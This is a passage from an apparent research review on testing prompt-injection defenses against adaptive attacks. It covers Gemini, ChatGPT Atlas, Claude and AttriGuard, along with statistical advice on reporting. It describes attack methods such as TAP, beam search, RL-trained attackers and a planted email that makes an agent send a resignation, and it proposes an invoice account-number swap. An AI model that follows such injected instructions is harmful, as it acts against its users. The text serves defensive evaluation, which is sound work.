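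A tester whose curve has flattened should therefore use the remaining budget for new searches from different starting points, and plot how many new cases each one breaks. Several restarts that break nothing new are better evidence than one long search, but they can still miss a case that can be broken. If each restart had a 25% chance of breaking a particular case, ten restarts would all fail about 6% of the time.

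## How AI developers and public bodies run adaptive tests

Most academic teams test a defense once, on whatever models they can afford to run. AI developers can repeat their attacks on every new version of their models and give the attacker information that outsiders rarely get, such as output probabilities or the model's private reasoning.

### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually full account of its tests, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested whether an injection could steal a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token from earlier in a user's conversation with Gemini. The user asks for a summary of an email or a meeting invitation in which the attacker has planted the injection. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a valid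 tool call that emails the private information to the attacker or writes it into a shared calendar event.

The attacker may know what the user will ask, but not the private information or the earlier conversation, so a single injection has to work across many conversations. Shi and colleagues generated 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario and used separate ones for preparing and testing the injections. They designed four attacks:

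- **Actor-critic.** One model writes an injection, and another suggests improvements based on how likely Gemini was to make the wanted tool call.
- **Beam search.** This adds random tokens to the end of a plain injection and keeps those that make the tool call more likely. It resembles GCG but needs no gradients, and in early trials it found widely applicable injections more efficiently.
- **TAP.** This version needs only Gemini's text. It scores each attempt by edit distance, which measures how much the output would have to change to become the wanted tool call. Shi and colleagues had tried an LLM judge, but it had trouble ranking failed attempts.
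- **Linear generation.** A model rewrites successful injections to fit new situations. It can produce thousands of varied injections, which Shi and colleagues used mainly as training data.

They ran the first three attacks on Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defense, in 12 scenarios. Each attack produced fewer than 20 injections, and the reported attack success rate (ASR) is for the best injection on 500 test conversations. In every scenario, at least one attack exceeded 70%. TAP used between about 1,100 and 4,900 queries per scenario, and producing a highly successful injection cost less than $10. Even random capitalization and missing vowels raised the ASR of one plain injection from 4% to 32%.

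### Eight defenses on Gemini 2.0

Shi and colleagues then tested eight defenses in one scenario, the theft of a passport number through the calendar. They first used injections prepared on the undefended model, then prepared new ones with each defense running. The highest ASR that any of the three attacks reached was:

| Defense | Prepared without the defense | Prepared against the defense |
|---|---|---|
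| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection (Gemini checks for an attack) | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

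Adaptation raised the highest attack success rate (ASR) against six of the eight defenses. Some individual attacks improved far more than the table shows. Against spotlighting, for example, the actor-critic attack's ASR rose from 18.0% to 82.4%.

Against the other two defenses, the adaptive attacks did worse than the injections prepared on the undefended model. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defenses gave the search poor feedback without removing the weakness, much as obfuscated gradients did in image classifiers. A real attacker could still use the earlier injections, so the worst-case ASR for the classifier that reads the retrieved text is at least 68.2%, not the 14.8% that a tester would have reported from the adaptive attacks alone.

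The classifier in the last row checks only whether the model's response fits the user's request, without reading the attacker's text. Writing a passport number into the calendar does not fit a request to summarize a meeting. A request to pay an invoice would be harder to judge, as it was for DRIFT. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the warning and the classifiers probably suit this simple scenario and may do worse when an attack takes several steps. The warning, which tells Gemini not to reveal private information, could also stop users from sharing their own data with people they trust.

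Results for one model may not hold for the next. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting kept the ASR of non-adaptive attacks at 3% or less in an email scenario, although the model often returned an empty response. On Gemini 2.0, the best non-adaptive attack reached an ASR of 75.2% against spotlighting in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues say their findings on the two generations often conflicted, and they recommend running new tests on every new version. They had attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that its general abilities improved dramatically while its resistance to injection did not.

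### Training Gemini on the attacks

For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind added successful injections to the training data. To get examples of good behavior, Shi and colleagues ran the model with the warning in place and kept the responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned the model on these responses and also used reinforcement learning. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar scenario tested whether the training generalized.

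A non-adaptive test suggested that the training had worked very well. On 1,799 prompts with injections prepared against Gemini 2.0, the ASR fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. Shi and colleagues then ran the attacks again on Gemini 2.5 itself:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
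| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the training reduced attack success by about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points, from about 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose TAP, and the training made little difference against TAP in the calendar scenario. The researchers write that without the adaptive tests they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

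Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the success rate of TAP attacks in the calendar scenario to 6.2%. The warning alone had lowered it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so the warning probably provided most of the protection.

The same three attacks helped generate the training data and then served as the test. Shi and colleagues say any protection against unknown attacks cannot be quantified. They found no noticeable loss of general ability, which is evidence against the common belief that training on attacks always makes a model less useful.

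### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, and described the method in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). While the attacker is still reasoning, it can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before submitting it.

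OpenAI's attacker model has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to the public. The reasoning can also show that a failed injection nearly worked, which helps the attacker model learn when successes are too rare for plain GRPO to make progress.

In one attack that the model found, a planted email contains instructions to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and sends the resignation. Other attacks took tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found. OpenAI trained the agent against the new attacks and released the updated version to all Atlas users.

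OpenAI doesn't report how often attacks on the agent succeeded before or after this training, or the number of attempts. Its account therefore shows that the attacker model found serious weaknesses, but not how much the update reduced them.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red, its later attacker model, with human attackers on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* (2026). The model's training environment imitated web browsing, email, calendars and code editing, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026).

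Few academic tests go beyond simulated accounts like AgentDojo's, but OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working system, an AI-run vending machine in its office. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red practiced in a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of one item to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price, and canceled another customer's order.

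OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but, as with CoER, the attacker used in the test had also generated training data for the model.

### Prompt injection results in system cards

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's cards for its Claude models have included success rates for repeated attempts. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) for the two newest models:

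| Model | Test | ASR, one attempt | ASR, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10; 63.0% with 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% with 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% with 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% with 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% with 15 |
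| Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% with 15 |

Opus 4.6's results varied widely by task, which a single figure would not show. No attack succeeded while the model was writing code, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it operated a graphical interface. Anthropic's additional safeguards helped with graphical interfaces, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

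The rows for different models do not show a trend, because the tests and the numbers of attempts changed. Sources can also disagree about what a test measured. VentureBeat says the Opus 4.5 figures are for coding, whereas The Decoder says they come from a benchmark of very strong attacks. A reader relying on VentureBeat would conclude that the success rate in coding had dropped from 63% to zero in one release.

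Anthropic has also used an adaptive attacker. VentureBeat reports that Shade, a system from the security firm Gray Swan, ran adaptive campaigns of up to 200 attempts against Claude models. Anthropic has separately reported a 1% attack success rate for an adaptive attacker that combines several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls that rate a meaningful risk.

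The IPI benchmark seems to be closer to a static test. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, it uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely, across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost stopped failing. If every model faces the same stored attacks, the results are useful for comparing models. With 15 attempts, the ASR was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5. The 2.0% is only a lower bound on Opus 5's ASR under adaptive attack.

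The same caution applies to a perfect score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its claim on a test of 129 scenarios in which no attack on the browser agent succeeded. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of a larger set, attacks could still plausibly succeed in about 2% of that set.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's results for a newer model, which scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. Its failure rate against indirect injections was therefore nearly 3%, about 290 times its rate against direct ones. Neither score is comparable with an ASR for 15 or 200 attempts.

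### Government and independent tests

Public bodies can test models they do not sell. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published work on agent hijacking, its name for indirect prompt injection against agents. It compared existing attacks with new ones, and single attempts with repeated attempts.

TechFeed reports that the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK AI Security Institute later helped Anthropic and Gray Swan develop the IPI benchmark. Anthropic therefore did not design the test alone, although it still published its own model's results.

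Gray Swan has since started its own public tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, ASR within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says that it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also works with companies it ranks, having supplied Anthropic's attacker and developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model still ranked last.

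### Checking a developer's figures

A developer that tests its own model chooses the attacker, the scenarios and when to stop. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to keep its capabilities from real attackers. This is a sensible precaution, but it means nobody else can run GPT-Red on a rival's model. Shi and colleagues describe their attacks in enough detail for others to build similar ones, but they attacked the core Gemini model, while the public product has further guardrails. An outsider who got a different result could not tell whether the difference came from the attack or the target.

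Outsiders can still attack the finished product. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has a mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 prompt injection scenarios against this mode ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

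Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Even counting the ten runs of each scenario as one, zero successes in 72 scenarios would be very unlikely if the true rate on such scenarios were 60%. Rehberger's attack differed in kind because it never told the model to do anything harmful.

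## What a defense paper should report

Readers could not tell from the zero score in the commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic mode that a different attack would succeed. They can judge such a score only if the testers describe the attack in enough detail. Researchers have published several sets of recommendations on what to report.

### Published recommendations

Carlini and colleagues wrote the most detailed list in 2019, for image classifiers. They included an item only if it would have exposed the flaw in several failed evaluations they knew of. The most important items include a precise threat model, an adaptive attack on the complete defense, accuracy without an attack, and released code and models. Omitting any of these can invalidate a paper's claims. Other items help catch a faulty attack. For example, a researcher can try a new attack on a defense that others have already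 broken. If it fails there too, the attack is probably at fault.

Carlini and colleagues warn researchers not to follow the checklist blindly. Some useless defenses would probably satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 did not. Even a completed checklist can tell a reader little. For example, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) later added an appendix that answers the list item by item. Its threat model entry names components the defense lacks, such as a detector, but not what the attacker knows or can do. Its entry for accuracy without an attack says only "We reported."

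For prompt injection, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, by Yuqi Jia and colleagues, gives the most specific advice on measuring utility. The StruQ and SecAlign papers report how often a judge preferred their models' answers to those of davinci003, an old OpenAI model. The defended and undefended models won about equally often, so the papers concluded that the training had preserved utility. Jia and colleagues instead compared the defended models directly with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Equally good models would each win about half the time, but StruQ's model won 21.6% of comparisons and SecAlign's won 36.4%. On a benchmark of seven language tasks, the undefended model scored 0.65, StruQ's 0.54 and SecAlign's 0.48.

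Jia and colleagues also object to judging a detector only by its AUC, which measures how well it ranks injected text above clean text. A detector that ranks texts well can still make many errors at the threshold it uses. PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the seven language tasks but flagged 89% of clean texts. Attention Tracker had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on multiple-choice questions but missed 69% of injections. A paper should therefore report the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold the detector will use.

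Carlini and colleagues also advise starting an attack from multiple random points, and note that earlier researchers had found using at least ten to be effective. Pandya and colleagues' comparison of GCG with random proposals shows why one run is not enough for text either. With one run per case, the difference in loss between the two methods had a standard deviation of 8.4 across cases. Averaging over up to five runs per case reduced it to 2.5. A researcher who ran each method only once could have concluded that either was far better, although on average they performed about the same.

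All of these researchers want the attack to fit the defense, but the advice on images does not always carry over to text. Carlini and colleagues call gradient-based optimization by far the most powerful kind of attack, and they treat a better result from an attack without gradients as strong evidence that the defense is hiding its gradients. Nasr and colleagues point out that gradient attacks are much less reliable on language models. It is therefore normal for a search to beat GCG, a gradient attack, on these models, and we can learn little about the defense from it.

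Researchers also disagree about how much a developer's own test can establish. Jia and colleagues ask developers to make their best effort to adapt existing attacks to their defense. But the developers of the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented had also attempted adaptive attacks. A developer's test is necessary, but outsiders need to be able to repeat and extend it. Carlini and colleagues report that the team behind the 2018 study of nine defenses spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. Released code would have saved most of the rebuilding time.

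### Items to report

The table below combines the published recommendations above with items marked "Inferred," which follow from the evidence on prompt injection.

| What to report | Reason | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's goal, knowledge and access | Without them, no experiment could contradict the claim | Testing only an attacker who does not know about the defense | Carlini and colleagues |
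| Changes to the attack for this defense | Default settings suit older defenses | Mistaking a poorly fitted attack for a strong defense | Carlini and colleagues; Jia and colleagues; Nasr and colleagues |
| At least two attack families, combined case by case | Each family can fail for its own reasons | Mistaking one method's blind spot for robustness | Carlini and colleagues for variety; the minimum of two is inferred |
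| The budget, and success at every level up to it | A rising curve means the attack stopped too soon | Crediting the defense with an early stop | Carlini and colleagues, for images |
| The same attack on the same model without the defense | It shows whether the attack works and how much the defense adds | Crediting the defense with the model's own resistance | Carlini and colleagues |
| Utility, and a detector's false positives | An agent that does nothing is hard to hijack | Calling a useless agent secure | Carlini and colleagues; Jia and colleagues |
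| The success check, and a manual review | LLM judges make mistakes | Reporting false successes or missing real ones | Nasr and colleagues |
| Excluded cases, with reasons and results | Exclusions can remove the hardest cases | Presenting a score on easier cases as a general one | Inferred |
| Results by user task and injection task | Successes often cluster | Hiding a serious weakness in an average | Inferred |
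| Random starts, repeated runs and intervals | Searches vary from run to run, and samples are small | Mistaking chance for a real difference | Carlini and colleagues for random starts; the rest is inferred |
| Code, the tested model, and an easy way to attack it | Developers overlook weaknesses in their own work | Leaving mistakes that nobody else can find | Carlini and colleagues; Nasr and colleagues |

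A threat model can assume too weak an attacker to be useful. Athalye and colleagues think the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training method and be able to query the model. If the defense relies on a secret, the paper should name it. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the developer can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

Developers can explain how they changed the attack by reporting their work in the same steps that Tramèr and colleagues followed. They first read each paper for reasons the defense might still fail. They then wrote a loss function to exploit the suspected weakness, chose a way to minimize that loss, and revised both after seeing what went wrong. If a paper reports the suspected weakness and the result of each attempt, readers can see which ideas nobody has tried.

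Jia and colleagues, for example, attacked StruQ and SecAlign. Both defenses strip their special marker tokens from incoming text, so the attack used the ordinary tokens whose internal representations were closest to those of the markers. Making this change in GCG raised the attack's score against SecAlign from 0.24 to 0.46 on the language tasks and from 0.72 to 0.88 on the multiple-choice questions.

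The same change did not help a handwritten attack. Its score against SecAlign on the language tasks fell from 0.06 to 0.04. On the undefended model it fell from 0.52 to 0.31, perhaps because the altered text was about twice as long and confused the model. A developer who had run only the altered handwritten attack could have truthfully called it adaptive, although it was weaker than the original. A defense paper should give results for both versions and count a case as broken if either works. If one attack breaks 30 cases out of 100 and another breaks 30 different ones, an attacker who can use both breaks 60.

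### How much a count of successes shows

Suppose an attack fails in all n test cases. If its true success rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 80 cases, p is about 3.7%. An attack that works in one case out of 30 could therefore fail in all 80. A tester needs 299 cases without a success to bring the bound below 1%, and almost 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%.

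The bound on the success rate applies only to the attack that the tester ran. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the static template failed in all 80 cases against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its true success rate is probably below 3.7%. Their adaptive search succeeded 71% of the time against the same defense.

The cases also need to be independent, but benchmark cases usually are not. AgentDojo, for example, reuses each injection task with many user tasks. AutoDojo never succeeded against CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini in 389 cases, but those cases contained only 21 injection tasks. Treating all 389 as independent gives an upper bound of 0.8% on the attack's success rate. If the outcome depended entirely on the injection task, there would be only 21 independent cases, and the bound would be 13%. The right figure is probably in between, so a paper should report the number of distinct tasks along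 with the number of cases.

When some attacks succeed, Wilson's formula gives an approximate 95% interval. With p̂ as the measured success rate and z = 1.96, the limits are:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

In Jia and colleagues' test, ordinary GCG succeeded against SecAlign in 18 of 25 multiple-choice cases (72%). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 52% to 86%, but it easily rules out the near-zero rate that the SecAlign paper reported for a single injected instruction. It can therefore take far fewer cases to show that a defense is weak than to show that it is strong.

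### Applying the table to AttriGuard

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test their defense more thoroughly than many developers do, which makes it a useful example. Before each tool call, AttriGuard has a language model rewrite the outside text to weaken anything that might steer the agent. It then repeats the agent's current step with the rewritten text and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes an equivalent one. The rewriting has three levels:

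1. Structured data, such as something that looks like a function call, becomes ordinary prose.
2. Orders also become third-person descriptions.
3. Stated reasons and prerequisites also disappear.

If a stranger's email contains an instruction for the choir assistant to send a remark, the rewritten version states only that the text mentions sending one. The assistant then has no reason to send the remark, so AttriGuard blocks the call.

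On AgentDojo, four static attacks never succeeded against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B. He, Zhu and colleagues then ran an adaptive search on 61 randomly chosen cases, with up to 200 queries per case. They don't give intervals, but the number of broken cases is enough to calculate them:

| Model and defense | Cases broken, of 61 | Adaptive ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
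| Gemini, MELON | 50 | 82% | 71–90% |
| Gemini, PIGuard | 32 | 52% | 40–64% |
| Gemini, PromptArmor | 18 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini, AttriGuard | 4 | 7% | 3–16% |
| Llama, PIGuard | 34 | 56% | 43–67% |
| Llama, PromptArmor | 25 | 41% | 30–54% |
| Llama, Meta-SecAlign | 15 | 25% | 16–37% |
| Llama, AttriGuard | 6 | 10% | 5–20% |

AttriGuard clearly did better than PIGuard, PromptArmor and MELON under this attack. Its lead over Meta-SecAlign is less certain, because the intervals overlap.

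**Attacker and budget.** AttriGuard's threat model is clear and suitably strong. The attacker knows the defense and the user's task and can see which calls AttriGuard blocks. The attack search used this information, since some injections were designed to stop the rewriting model from altering them. On Gemini, raising the limit from 200 to 500 queries produced more successful attacks against every other defense but no additional ones against AttriGuard, so the lower limit probably does not explain AttriGuard's low attack success rate.

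However, He, Zhu and colleagues used only one attack family, and they do not name the model that wrote the injections. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, the same search was far less successful with a weaker attacker model. The adaptive results also lack an undefended baseline, but this matters less because the search succeeded in 82% of cases against MELON, so it can work on Gemini.

The result for Meta-SecAlign is more worrying. He, Zhu and colleagues adapted their search from one by Nasr and colleagues that had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 96% of test cases, but the adapted search succeeded in only 25%. The two tests used different cases, and the earlier search could use up to 800 queries, but He, Zhu and colleagues do not discuss why the success rates differ. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to explain any result that contradicts earlier work. If the adapted search missed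 weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign, it may also have missed some in AttriGuard.

**Excluded cases.** He, Zhu and colleagues removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 cases. These either involved no tool call or came from requests in which the user lets outside text fully determine an action, such as completing a to-do list. They disclose the exclusion, and developers may limit what they claim for a defense. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model does not break a defense, though researchers can still learn something important from it.

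But users do make such requests, and AutoDojo succeeded most often on the ones that left the action open. If static attacks had succeeded in all 62 excluded cases, their success rate against AttriGuard would be 6.6% instead of zero. The exclusion may also favor AttriGuard over CaMeL, which tracks where data came from and might stop some of those attacks.

AttriGuard's rewriting preserves names and numbers, which suggests an attack for outsiders to try. If a stranger replaces the account number on an invoice, the agent will probably make the same payment before and after the rewriting, and AttriGuard will allow it. He, Zhu and colleagues would probably treat this attack as outside their threat model, but a company whose agent pays invoices would need to know how often it succeeds.

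Their second benchmark has the opposite problem. He, Zhu and colleagues claim in the abstract a static ASR of 0% across four models and two benchmarks, but on Agent Security Bench the average ASR with AttriGuard ranged from 17% for Gemini to 52% for Qwen3-32B. They explain that in some of these cases the user requests the sensitive action, so AttriGuard is right to allow it. But they don't remove those cases or say how many there are, so readers cannot calculate the ASR for the attacks AttriGuard is meant to stop.

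He, Zhu and colleagues measured utility in their main tests with the second level of rewriting but ran the adaptive attacks with the third, so no result shows both the utility and the adaptive attack success rate of the same configuration. The loss in utility from moving to the third level may be small, since in a smaller test on GPT-4.1-mini it lowered utility from 70.6% to 67.6%.

The undefended baseline may not be fully comparable either. On Gemini, utility rose from 57.6% without AttriGuard to 67.4% with it, even though a check that only blocks calls should not help an agent complete tasks. AttriGuard also instructs the agent to make independent tool calls together, which might have helped. Giving the undefended agent the same instruction would show whether it did.

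**Individual tasks and checks.** AgentDojo's programs determined whether each attack succeeded, and He, Zhu and colleagues also inspected every successful attack on AttriGuard. All the successful attacks had the same injection task, to get the agent to visit a certain website. The attacker only had to hint that the site had more information to make visiting it look like a reasonable part of the user's task. The paper does not say how many of the 61 cases had this injection task. AttriGuard might have failed in nearly all the cases that did, and the 7% average would not show it.

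The AttriGuard paper released its code and scripts for running the defended agent but kept the successful injections private to prevent misuse, so outsiders can test AttriGuard with a new attack. The most useful next test would combine a different attack family with the excluded requests and measure utility at the same level of rewriting.

### Shared attack tools

He, Zhu and colleagues could have reported some of the missing information, such as the attacker model's name and the results for each injection task, with almost no extra work. Running more attacks takes a lot of compute. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, testing a single defense on 80 cases with up to 800 queries each could require 64,000 runs of the agent.

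A tester has to divide such a budget between cases and queries. The same 64,000 runs would cover 320 cases with 200 queries each. If no attack succeeded, the upper bound would fall from 3.7% to 0.9%, but it would apply to a weaker attack. Nasr and colleagues found that most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the larger sample would often be the better choice. If the success curve is still rising at 200 queries, the tester should instead use the runs for longer searches.

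Shared programs such as AutoDojo, for agents, and PIArena, for tasks without tools, can reduce the work of building an attack. They also make results easier to compare, because teams can use the same starting injections, attacker model and number of rounds. If AttriGuard had also used AutoDojo, readers could compare its ASR directly with those of ROPE and Progent. Providers update and withdraw commercial attacker models, so such comparisons will not stay possible indefinitely. Teams should record the exact model version and keep every injection, at least for reviewers.

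Both programs use the same general method against every defense, so neither is a complete adaptive test. For example, AttriGuard preserves numbers, but neither program would necessarily exploit that by replacing an account number. A developer still has to look for weaknesses specific to the defense.

A shared attack can also become a fixed target. It adapts its injections to each defense, but its method stays the same, so developers can revise a defense until that method fails. GCG was a standard test of this kind when SecAlign's developers reported almost no successful attacks. With better starting strings, GCG then succeeded in most cases. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own attacks as targets, but RETA's developers used that study's genetic search to compare versions of their defense before reporting its results in the final test.

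Developers can reduce this risk by using a shared attack during development, then testing the final defense with an attack that played no part in choosing the defense or its settings, preferably one designed by somebody else. If that attack succeeds and they revise the defense, they need another new attack for the next test. This takes considerable resources, and a small team may be able to run only the shared attack. The team can still publish a useful result if it limits its claim to that attack and the search budget used.
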